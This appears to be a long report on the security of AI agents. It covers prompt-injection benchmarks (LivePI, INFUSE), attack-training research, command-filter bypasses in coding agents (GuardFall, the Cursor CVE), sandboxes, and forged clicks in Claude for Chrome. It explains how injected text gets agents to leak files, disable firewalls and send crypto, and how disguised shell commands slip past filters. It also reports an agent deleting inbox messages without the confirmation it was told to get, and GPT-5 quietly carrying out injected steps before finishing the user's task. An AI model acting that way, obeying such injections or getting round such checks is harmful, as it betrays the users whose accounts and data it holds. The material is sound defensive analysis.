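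Even the vendor can't always easily tell a flaw from a bad configuration. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported in February that a stranger's settings file could run commands through Claude Code's action. HackerOne, the service that handles Anthropic's bug reports, classed this as a configuration issue in an automated reply. Anthropic reopened the report the same day, rated it low in severity and later fixed the problem.

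Projects share the responsibility because they choose the triggers and supply the secrets, and they do not always respond quickly to warnings. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* describes private warnings about 187 previously unknown flaws, to which maintainers had sent 26 replies when the study appeared. But projects can only act on risks they know about. Even if a CVE was the wrong way to report Guan's findings, the vendors could have published a short advisory that named the affected tools and told users to keep secrets out of runs that strangers can influence.

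## LivePI and INFUSE: how often agents follow injected instructions

The disclosures about GitHub agents don't show how often an ordinary injection succeeds. A benchmark can measure this under fixed conditions. Its designers plant many injections where an agent will read them and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. Two benchmarks from 2026, LivePI and INFUSE, used agents that ran real commands instead of simulated ones.

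### LivePI: an assistant with working accounts

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed on users' machines. The researchers ran it on a rented server, gave it a shell, a web browser, a Gmail account and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, and added it to groups on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. They controlled every account, so a successful attack could send a real email without harming anyone.

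They planted injections in seven places: the three group chats, an email, a to-do list on the server, a public code repository, and a programming tutorial on a web page. Their threat model also lists API responses and executable files, but the tests do not treat either as a separate channel. The attacker had five goals:

- find wallet files and email them to an outsider
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
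- download and run an unknown script
- forward a summary of the private inbox
- send cryptocurrency

Ten templates supplied the wording for emails, files and web pages. One puts the harmful step at the end of an ordinary checklist, and another includes a fake record of earlier approvals. The feasible combinations of place, wording and goal came to 169 cases. An attack counted as a success only if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked the sent mail, transactions or settings when a goal left such traces.

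| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web page (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

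The totals depend heavily on how many cases each channel contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 cases, 15 of them in group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%, while GPT-5.3-Codex's would still be about 20%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for an assistant that reads email and files, but it made no difference in these tests for one in a group chat.

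Unlike the other attacks, the repository attacks ran their harmful code when the agent imported a package. The model could trigger it just by using the package, without following a written instruction, much as Claude did in Khan's test on Cline. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and even with fifty, an agent could pass by chance. One that fell for 5% of attacks would resist all fifty, if they were independent, about 8% of the time.

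### Why every group-chat attack worked

By default, OpenClaw let any member of a group address the agent. It added each member's message to the context with the label "user", the same label it gave the owner's messages, while it labeled emails and files as tool results. The attacks succeeded even from an account that had never paired with the agent and could not message it privately.

Training models to respect these labels would not help here, because the label was wrong and a model that respected it would still have obeyed the stranger. The chat software identifies who sent each message, so ordinary code could label outsiders' messages as untrusted or accept requests only from the owner. The second option would also stop colleagues in the group from using the assistant, and it may have been added to the group for them to use.

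Zhao and colleagues call the label one principal cause. The form of the message may be another, since a chat attack was a direct request to an agent that had no other task. OpenClaw already restricted some tools to the owner, but an outsider's message could still influence how the agent used the rest of its tools.

### The gate that allows, reviews or blocks

The researchers then added two layers of ordinary code. The first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, such as a request to reveal hidden instructions. The second examines each proposed tool call and allows it, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The decision depends on the tool, the arguments, the first layer's findings and whether untrusted content has entered the session.

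With this gate, GPT-5.3-Codex's attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. The gate interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, holding eight for review and blocking one.

Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules to protect the resources that their own attacks targeted, and they say that the zero does not establish general protection. They also counted a call held for review as a stopped attack, which assumes that the reviewer refuses it. The low number of interruptions may not generalize either, because the rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. A firm with more to protect would need more rules and would probably interrupt its staff more often.

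### INFUSE: long jobs in a container

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work in a terminal. They wrote 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. They ran each task in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. The agent could run any shell command, one per turn.

The researchers wrote 56 attacks that aimed to steal data, tamper with it, gain privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software. They planted the attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. Separate software tracked 12 ways text could reach the agent, including through logs, error messages, repository records and the output of programs the agent had just run. An agent might treat such program output as more reliable than a stranger's file because its own command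 produced it.

Tests of 19 models without defences produced 26,220 attacked runs. A language model judged whether the injection had changed the agent's actions or decisions, and ordinary code checked for traces such as an altered credential. The mean attack success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the code checks.

| Model | Judged compromised | Concrete trace found | User's task completed under attack |
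|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

Many of Sonnet's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, so its 3.2% does not show that it is robust. GPT-5's results are more worrying than its attack success rate alone suggests, because it often treated an injected instruction as a normal prerequisite of the job, carried it out, and then finished the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually find nothing wrong. Outright refusals were rare for every model, at 1% or less.

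Attack success also varied by task, averaging 4.6% on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing one. Security tasks were not reliably safer, and one reached 49.1%.

In a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. It also raised false alarms, which partly offset the misses. Across 2,996 runs, it labeled 19.5% as compromised. A majority vote of three judges from different companies, which agreed closely with people, put the figure at 17.6%. GPT-4o-mini's overall rate is therefore more reliable than its verdict on any single run.

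### Why the two sets of numbers do not compare

INFUSE's mean of 19.6% falls in the middle of LivePI's range of totals, 10.7% to 29.6%, only by coincidence. The benchmarks share no models, and INFUSE has no group chat, the channel where LivePI's attacks always succeeded. They also define success differently: INFUSE's judge counts an agent as compromised if it starts to carry out an injected order and then fails, while LivePI requires the attacker to reach the goal.

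The software around the model changes the result too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple shell program and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Part of that drop may be chance, because attacks chosen for having succeeded once will sometimes fail when repeated under the same conditions. Still, an attack success rate describes a model inside a particular program with particular tools, so a buyer cannot apply a benchmark's rate to a different product.

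### Attacks in the wild

Neither benchmark measures how often attackers attempt injections, because the researchers planted every one. Evidence from real systems is mostly individual cases, such as the Bankr theft, the issue title at Cline and the hidden text that Microsoft found in public repositories. These cases show that attacks occur outside laboratories, but they don't give a rate, because nobody has counted the agents that encountered an injection and ignored it.

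Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 competition in which participants broke all 13 models, across 41 scenarios, with more than 8,000 successful attacks. The result shows what motivated people can do, but it is little evidence of how many criminals are doing the same, because the participants were there to break agents.

The known cases probably understate the number of successful attacks. The Bankr theft was visible on a public ledger, and a security company noticed the Cline release because it monitors npm. An agent that leaks a file and then completes its work, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE, gives the victim little reason to investigate. A short list of confirmed incidents could therefore mean that few people are attacking or that few victims have noticed. Zhao and colleagues say their tests cannot replace long-term measurement in real deployments.

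### What the system cards report

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Anthropic's cards include prompt injection results, which vary widely with the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, citing the card for Claude Opus 4.6, that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

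Later models did better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports in that card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but that its overall resistance to malicious attacks was roughly comparable to that of two earlier models. The smaller Sonnet 5 also improved on Sonnet 4.6, particularly against injection, according to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a November card for newer models, which also has a section on injection into agents.

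The improvement is large enough that readers who formed their view from the agents of 2024 should revise it. The cards are more informative than a single benchmark score when they separate settings and count repeated attempts. For a firm whose agent operates websites, the most relevant figure is the one for graphical interfaces, which for Opus 4.6 was far worse than the one for coding.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

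If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Better training that cuts the rate to 0.1% reduces this chance to about 10%, but an attacker can raise it back to about 63% by sending 1,000 emails instead of 100.

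Real attempts are not independent, because the same model mostly gives the same response to the same text, and some agents are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose nine agents in ten never follow a certain injection and the tenth follows it 10% of the time. The average success rate is 1%. If attempts were independent at that rate, 100 of them would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. But 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because they almost always succeed on the vulnerable agent and never on the others.

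If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 86% of cases by the tenth attempt. They had succeeded in only 78.6% by the 200th, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Calculating the risk of repeated attempts from a published rate as if they were independent will often exaggerate the danger to a typical agent.

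The opposite error comes from attackers who learn. The probability then changes from one attempt to the next, and the chance of at least one success becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ can rise as the attacker finds out what the agent ignores. A fixed test set leaves this out. Its authors wrote the attacks before they saw the defence, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones, so a good score is optimistic about an attacker who adapts.

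He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained agents to resist injection and then tested both kinds of attack on them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that prewritten attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of adaptation, because the second test used 40 tasks chosen as weak spots and gave the attacker many chances at each. But a real attacker would also look for weak spots and try more than once.

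### When a larger collection of attacks trains a weaker agent

PIPETTE also found that agents trained on more attacks can be easier to hijack, a result Zorz reported in November. Developers commonly use a program to generate injections, keep the ones that work, and train the agent to resist them. PIPETTE compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

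The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three attack methods not used in training. Under the attack method that worked best against each copy, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed 11. The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three remaining set-ups, which used a second small model or a different training method.

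They think the reason is that the programs repeat themselves. A program rewarded for each success has little incentive to look for a second trick once it has a good one, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Both programs include a measure to encourage variety, but it is based on wording, so rephrasing the same trick satisfies it. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick.

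The headline claim is less well supported than the explanation for it. Apart from the gap of eight tasks, the differences were one or two tasks out of 40, and in the fourth set-up the result was reversed by one task. The large and small collections of attacks also came from different programs, so something about PISmith's attacks other than their number could be responsible. The training still helped, because even the weaker trained copy resisted on 21 of the 40 tasks, while simple attacks had broken all 40 on the untrained Qwen3-4B. Developers should keep training on attacks but stop treating the number of attacks as a measure of quality.

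He and colleagues' own system sorts attacks by strategy. If $s$ is 1 when an attack works and 0 when it fails, and $E$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well known strategies explain it, the generating program earns an extra reward of

$$s\,(1 - E).$$

An attack gets the full bonus only if it is new and it works. A reworded copy of a familiar trick has $E$ near 1 and gets almost no bonus. The resulting agents were the ones that held adaptive attackers to 10% or less.

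Training can also make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 40% of them before training but only 15% after it learned to imitate recorded good behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks. Its attack success rate was among the lowest in the comparison, but an agent that gives up whenever a document looks odd will also resist injections. When the researchers instead rewarded the same model for finishing the user's task while ignoring the attacker, it still completed only 30%. One score for a whole run does not show which step went wrong. The method developed by He and colleagues therefore also gives feedback on individual tokens, and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Their Qwen agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original model.

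### What training and filters are good for

INFUSE includes a comparison of defences on some of its most vulnerable tasks, where attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58.2% of the time.

| Defence | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated instruction to follow only the user's original request | 14.3% |
| Labels around everything the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Rewriting what the agent reads in neutral language | 41.9% |
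| Separate model that screens text (Qwen Guard) | 43.8% |
| Separate model that screens text (Llama Guard) | 44.0% |

The simplest defence, a few sentences in the prompt with a reminder after each step, worked best. It cut successful injections by about three quarters, but also lowered one model's completion of ordinary work by 17 percentage points. The screening models did poorly, perhaps because their developers built them to detect harmful conversations rather than instructions buried in a configuration file. Training the model itself to resist injection also worked. In a separate set of runs, the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, cut the success rate from 29.6% to 7.8%.

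These reductions are useful even when a strict control checks the model's actions. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 injected emails in a month, and a payment rule holds every transfer to an unknown account until the owner approves it. If the model follows 20% of the injections, the owner has to review 200 fraudulent requests and may start approving them without reading. If it follows 0.4%, the owner has only four to review. A model that resists injections also protects against harms that no rule on tool calls can catch, such as a misleading summary that leads the owner to make a bad decision.

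Training and filters still do not provide a *security boundary*, a point that an attacker cannot cross whatever text they write. INFUSE's attackers did not rewrite their injections to get around each defence, so 14.3% probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

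That was in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. No security measure is perfect, and the newest models' rate of well below 1% is good enough for some agents. People tolerate spam filters that let some messages through because an unwanted email wastes only a few seconds, and an agent that sorts photographs is in a similar position. But if an agent can empty an account, one success in several hundred attempts may lose everything in it, and an attacker can usually make that many attempts.

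However, moving the check outside the model does not guarantee a better result. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL, two systems that limit an agent's actions with a fixed policy, to their shell-based agent. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models, and Progent sharply reduced the useful work that three of them completed. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. The original systems check structured tool calls, while INFUSE's agent writes free-form shell commands, so a policy check must first determine what the shell will do with each command.

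## GuardFall: command filters that misread what the shell will run

INFUSE's policy checks had to handle shell commands, which are small programs whose text can differ from what the computer runs. Bash, a widely used shell, fills in stored values and runs any nested commands before it runs a line. For example, a developer can have it create a folder named after the current month without typing the month. A filter that inspects the line beforehand has to predict what Bash will turn it into.

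*GuardFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 30 June 2026, tested how well popular open-source agents block disguised commands. The researchers found each agent's filter in its source code and ran it against such commands. They then attacked complete agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a marker file to show whether a harmful command had run. Ten of the eleven agents could let disguised commands through to the shell.

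| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search on the command's text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all test commands got through, including 16 of 16 for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
| Pattern search after splitting the text into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| A person's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No check once automatic approval is on |
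| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The user's machine is safe until someone turns the container off |
| Word splitting and four further checks | Continue | None of 21 got through without a prompt or refusal |

Only five of the ten had a filter that misread commands. The other five had no filter or relied on a container, so they need different fixes.

The attack also requires the model to write the harmful command. Sonnet 4.6 refused to do this when asked outright but did it when the command looked like a routine step in a project's instructions. The command then has to run without a person's approval, or outside the container. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* calls the process complex but says the complexity is unlikely to deter attackers. The live attacks all used one model on macOS, and the survey left out closed products such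 as Cursor and Claude Code.

The developers of two of the three weakest filters do not present them as a security boundary. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* describes the company's rules for refusing commands as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent". A copy of OpenCode's *Security* policy likewise says that permission prompts keep users aware of what the agent is doing and do not isolate it. That is a fair defence where accidents are concerned, because a command that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is unlikely to be disguised. But Adversa argues that such filters make teams confident enough to turn off human approval, which leaves the filter as the only protection against attackers.

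Continue did better because its checker works out more of what Bash will do. It splits a command into the words Bash will use and asks the user about any command that contains a stored value. It applies the same rules to nested commands and asks before a command's output goes to another program that could execute it. It also refuses a fixed list of destructive commands, even if the user has allowed them.

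Adversa lists two kinds of command that the checker still misjudges, so it overstates the case when it calls this design sound. In Continue's command-line version, automatic mode also skipped the prompts. Of 24 test commands, 18 ran or would have run, and only the fixed list stopped the other six. Cursor has acquired Continue, and Continue's repository is no longer maintained, but the code is still available. Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild the checker in two days.

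### Why the checker and the shell must agree

Let $s$ be the text of a command, and $\sigma$ the state of the machine when the command runs, including stored values and files. The shell turns these into $R(s, \sigma)$, a list of programs to start and the arguments for each. The checker has its own reading of the text, $C(s)$. Its approvals are reliable only if

$$C(s) = R(s, \sigma) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ it approves.}$$

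The condition does not cover commands that the checker refuses, so a checker can ignore most of the shell's grammar as long as it approves only commands it can read with certainty.

A flaw in the code editor Cursor showed that the state $\sigma$ is easy to overlook. Users could list commands for Cursor's agent to run without asking. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, reported for Pillar Security that certain commands built into the shell ran without approval even when the list was empty. Docker explains that the checker looked for programs stored on disk, and built-in commands are not stored there. An attacker could use them to change settings that other programs read when they start. The developer might then approve a familiar command that did something quite different under the new settings.

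The checker missed the first command altogether. It parsed the second correctly but didn't account for how the machine's state had changed what that command would do. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the flaw scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity and version 2.3 fixed it. Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and the fix arrived in January 2026.

Cursor now requires the user's approval for any command that its parser cannot classify. This blocks the silent first step without requiring Cursor to list every built-in command that might be dangerous. The new rule does not track the machine's state, so what an approved command does could still change in another way, such as through an altered project file. Cursor describes its allowlist as "best-effort" and discourages users from relying on it. In November 2025, HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* recorded an earlier bypass of the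 same allowlist.

### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist has to cover every harmful command and every way of writing it. In Adversa's tests, a filter with thirty patterns failed at the same rate as one with three. An allowlist has to cover only the commands that a job needs.

Adversa ran the same 13 commands through Cline's optional filter in two configurations. Eight got through when the filter used only a denylist, and two got through when it also used an allowlist. The second figure depends on which programs the user has allowed. Many programs that normally only read files can also change or delete them when run with certain options, so an allowlist entry that names only the program is too broad. An entry that also specifies the options is safer, but the user then has to add more entries.

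Even a precise entry does not determine what an approved program will do. In one of Adversa's attacks, an outsider proposes a change to the file that contains a project's build instructions. The agent then runs the project's tests with the usual short command, and the build program deletes the developer's cloud credentials. Adversa carried out this attack against Plandex, which has no filter. A filter that read the command perfectly would not have stopped the attack, because the command contained only the instruction to run the tests.

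Denylists are still useful as a final block that no setting can override. Hermes has a short list of catastrophic commands, such as erasing a whole disk, and refuses to run them even when the user has turned off all approvals. Such a list rarely inconveniences users because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to let an agent run those commands.

### Parsing the whole grammar

A full parser turns a command into a tree that shows where each part begins and ends. This reliably finds a second command joined to the first, but it does not evaluate the parts. Opencode used a full parser and still failed all 16 tests, because it then searched the raw text of each part for forbidden patterns. A checker would often have to run a nested command to learn what it will produce, before deciding whether it is safe.

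OpenAI's Codex avoids this problem by interpreting only simple commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few basic connectors. It then compares each command's list of arguments with the user's rules and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If a line is more complicated, Codex treats all of it as one script. A rule that allows an ordinary `git add` will not match that script, so the rule does not automatically approve it.

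GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a July 2026 draft for the software that approves Copilot's shell commands, similarly forbids developers from treating the parser's output as proof that a command is safe, and requires a refusal when the input is ambiguous. It also recommends running the same test commands through every version of the parser and requiring identical results. That would catch disagreements between versions, but not a mistake about Bash that they all share. Testing them against Bash itself, in a disposable container, would more directly address the fault that Adversa found.

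### What to do with a command the checker cannot read

A command that the checker cannot classify may well be harmless, but if the checker approves all such commands, an attacker only has to write a confusing one, which is much easier than writing one that looks safe.

When the code editor Zed cannot determine how the shell will interpret a command, it can still refuse the command but cannot approve it automatically. A change called *Fix shell injection vulnerability in terminal tool permissions (#47807)* disables automatic approval whenever parsing fails or the parser does not support the user's shell. After a later change, *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system (#48436)*, the checker compares its rules with the words as the shell will interpret them. If it cannot work those out, it applies the rules to the original text, with automatic approval still disabled.

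If a person is present, the software can ask them to review a command that the parser could not read, though they may not understand it either. An unattended job should refuse to run the command. Hermes asks the user and refuses if no answer comes within five minutes.

Refusing a command disrupts an agent less than a person, because the model can rewrite the command more simply and try again. OpenAI lets users attach a reason to each rule and recommends that rules forbidding a command include an alternative. The rewritten command goes through the same check, so the explanation gives an attacker no extra authority, although it may help them find a mistake in the rules.

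### A tool that accepts only an issue number

Software can avoid most of these problems by not using a shell. Suppose an agent needs to read bug reports on GitHub. Its developers give it a tool with one argument, the issue number, and the model supplies 4127. Ordinary code checks that value and then asks the operating system to start GitHub's command-line program with a list of separate values:

`["gh", "issue", "view", "4127"]`

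The operating system starts the first item as a program and passes it the other three. No shell interprets the list, so punctuation inside a value cannot start another command, just as a parameterised query prevents a value from being interpreted as SQL. The checker and the program receive the same values, with the same boundaries between them.

But the program still interprets each value. RyotaK found that GitHub's program accepts web addresses as well as issue numbers, so a steered agent could have put a secret into an address and sent it to an attacker's server. Anthropic responded with a script that accepts exactly one value, containing only digits.

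| Value supplied by the model | Result |
|---|---|
| `4127` | The tool opens issue 4127 |
| `#4127` | Refused |
| `4127 4128` | Refused |
| `latest` | Refused |
| A web address | Refused |

The second value is a reasonable way to write an issue number, and if it is refused, the agent has to try again. The developers could accept it by removing the symbol before the check, as long as they then pass on the exact value they checked.

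Claude still starts Anthropic's script through a shell, so another rule has to stop Claude from running GitHub's program directly. An agent with a dedicated tool and no shell needs no such rule. An attacker could still make the agent open the wrong issue, or put another injection in the issue's text, but could not use the tool to delete a file or contact another site.

Developers can also enforce the separation in the code that starts programs. SciTeX, a small library, rejects any command passed as a single string and accepts only a program with a list of arguments. This prevents programmers from accidentally reintroducing the shell. The library does not check whether the program or its arguments are acceptable, so the digit check is still necessary.

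### What an operating-system sandbox adds

A sandbox limits a command's effects as they happen, whereas a filter has to predict them. To open a file or connect to a website, a process must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. In a sandbox, the kernel checks each request against rules set in advance and refuses anything they don't allow. Bash has already interpreted the command by the time the kernel checks these requests, so the way an attacker wrote it doesn't matter. The same rules apply to any program that the process starts. A sandbox would also have stopped the altered build file from reaching the credentials if they were outside the permitted folders.

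According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks before its file tools go outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. The optional sandbox limits what the command itself can do. Adversa's preferred stopgap is to start the agent with a different home folder, so that programs do not find credentials in the usual place. This is easy to set up, but a process can still open the real folder by its full path.

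Zed now sandboxes its agent's shell by default. Commands cannot use the network, write outside the project, or change the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records. The agent can request more access, and the user sees the request and the stated reason. The agent cannot request write access to Git's folder, because a file placed there could later run outside the sandbox.

A sandbox cannot distinguish permitted actions that serve the user from those that serve an attacker. Docker, which sells a sandbox for coding agents, describes how the Cursor attack would play out inside it. The malicious command would still run, but it would not find the file containing the developer's SSH key, a credential for logging in to servers and publishing code. However, the sandbox provides a connection to the key so that ordinary publishing works. The attacker could therefore use the key while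 the sandbox runs, within the network rules, but could not copy it.

Permitted files cause a similar problem. Docker shares the project folder with the developer's machine by default, so an agent can leave a file there that another program later runs outside the sandbox. According to Docker, in July Pillar published a series of escapes from four coding agents' sandboxes that worked in this general way. Giving the agent its own copy of the project prevents this if someone reviews the changes before bringing them back. A permitted service can also carry stolen data, as GitHub did in Guan's attack on Copilot. Zed warns that operating systems have bugs too, and that a sandbox will not correct a permission the user made too broad.

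Lisichkin concludes that developers should abandon allowlists and let agents run anything inside an isolated environment. Adversa objects that users often turn containers off, and that isolation helps little when the valuable files are already inside. Both objections are correct, and they are reasons to keep credentials out of the sandbox and make it harder to turn off. A filter is still not a good substitute, because no filter that reads only the command can detect an altered build file. Codex uses both a filter and a sandbox. Its rules decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, so a command that the checker cannot read can still run inside.

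### Why agents keep a general shell

Coding agents need to build programs, run tests, install components and record changes, and every programming language has its own software for these jobs. A single shell tool lets an agent run all of this software. Without it, developers would have to write and maintain a separate tool for each program, and the agent could not continue when a project needed a program they had not anticipated.

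Models also tend to use many of the shell's features. In a February note preserved in *Agent IDE* (2026), a copy of Codex's code, Dylan Hurd wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex "really likes to write complicated shell scripts". The model also suggested approval rules that would not have covered the scripts it had just written. When models write such commands, strict checkers interrupt developers more often. Continue asks permission for the harmless command that names a folder after the month. Adversa expects several such prompts per session, and developers who tire of them turn on automatic approval.

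These protections also have compatibility problems. xoofee (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.119.0 on Windows*, reports that rules meant to permanently approve a few common Git commands did not work reliably on that system. Zed's parser does not support three less common shells, and its sandbox does not work with ordinary Windows shells. Containers can be slow or awkward to set up, which is one reason users switch to the local modes in Adversa's survey.

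These reasons are much weaker for agents that do a narrow job, such as sorting bug reports. A coding agent can run its shell in a sandbox with no valuable credentials, and use separate tools with checked arguments to publish a release or send a message. The developer can then no longer build, test and publish with a single script, because publishing has to go through its own tool.

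## Claude for Chrome: a forged click taken as the user's consent

Many agents ask a person to approve actions that can't be judged by rules. This works only if the answer comes from that person. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, accepted clicks that no person had made.

Claude for Chrome is an *extension*, a program that users add to their browser. It can read pages, follow links and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. According to The Hacker News (2026), it also detects clicks on a particular button on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. Clicking it opens Claude's side panel with one of nine built-in tasks loaded.

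Scripts can also generate clicks, which the browser marks differently from a person's, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark. Another extension that the user had allowed to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore put the button on the page, choose a task and trigger the click itself, which Manifold did with six lines of code.

### What the forged click could reach

Three of the nine tasks read private data: the user's Gmail, their latest Google document with its comments, and their calendar. Three others use the DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow websites, and the rest are practice exercises for new users. Some tasks also make changes, such as one described in TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* that finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links.

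Manifold showed that a rogue extension could trigger Claude to open private mail. Press accounts do not describe a way for the extension to collect what Claude then read, so the finding does not show that it could steal the mail.

By default, Claude asks before acting, so the forged task doesn't run until the user clicks an approval box. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs with no prompt, and the rating rises to 9.6.

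Manifold also found that a setting in the side panel's web address could switch off the permission checks. A red banner warns the user only after the session has started. At the time, only Claude for Chrome could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another bug to exploit the setting. Manifold recommends that the panel always start in the mode that requires the user's permission.

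### Anthropic's response

The forged click got past Anthropic's repair of an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed. In the spring, LayerX, another security company, had found that Claude for Chrome trusted any message from claude.ai without checking which script had sent it, so a rogue extension could give Claude any instruction. In May Anthropic limited outside callers to the nine fixed tasks. This was a large improvement because attackers could no longer write the instructions. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the repair did not restrict who could request those tasks.

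Manifold reported both findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed them. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the address setting as informative, because the extension uses that setting only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal report on the wider problem as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both faults still there. Anthropic had not replied publicly by 14 July.

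Companies routinely close duplicate reports, but closing this one left the repair dependent on another report, which Anthropic marked resolved while the fault remained. Manifold's proposed repair is one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. It would block the demonstrated attack and hardly affect users. Even a real click would not prove that the user wanted the task, though, because an extension that can alter a page can also mislead people about what a button does. A start button inside Claude's own panel would be harder for another extension to tamper with.

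### A forged trigger is not an injected prompt

Manifold used OWASP's list of risks to classify the attack as indirect prompt injection. That label is misleading because Anthropic, not the attacker, had written the instructions. Claude correctly carried out a task that the extension presented as the user's choice. The attack worked the same way whether the panel ran Opus, Sonnet or Fable, and a model with perfect resistance to injection would have been just as vulnerable.

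Both kinds of attack produce a confused deputy. The rogue extension had permission to run on claude.ai but not to read Gmail. Claude had the user's Gmail login and used it on the extension's behalf, much as the invoice assistant would use the owner's payment credential for a stranger. To limit an injection, software has to check what the agent does, whereas to stop a forgery it has to verify who started the run. Anthropic's GitHub Action failed to verify this when it accepted any bot.

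### What an approval must show and cover

Attackers can forge approvals as well as triggers. Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, reported in November that a script had clicked the "Allow" buttons of Claude Dispatch. Dispatch, which Anthropic is retiring, is a feature for sending work to another computer. An approval therefore has to come through a channel that neither the agent nor the content it reads can write to, and software has to enforce the approval requirement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

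For the $4,800 invoice, a sound approval would need five properties.

| Property | In the invoice example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
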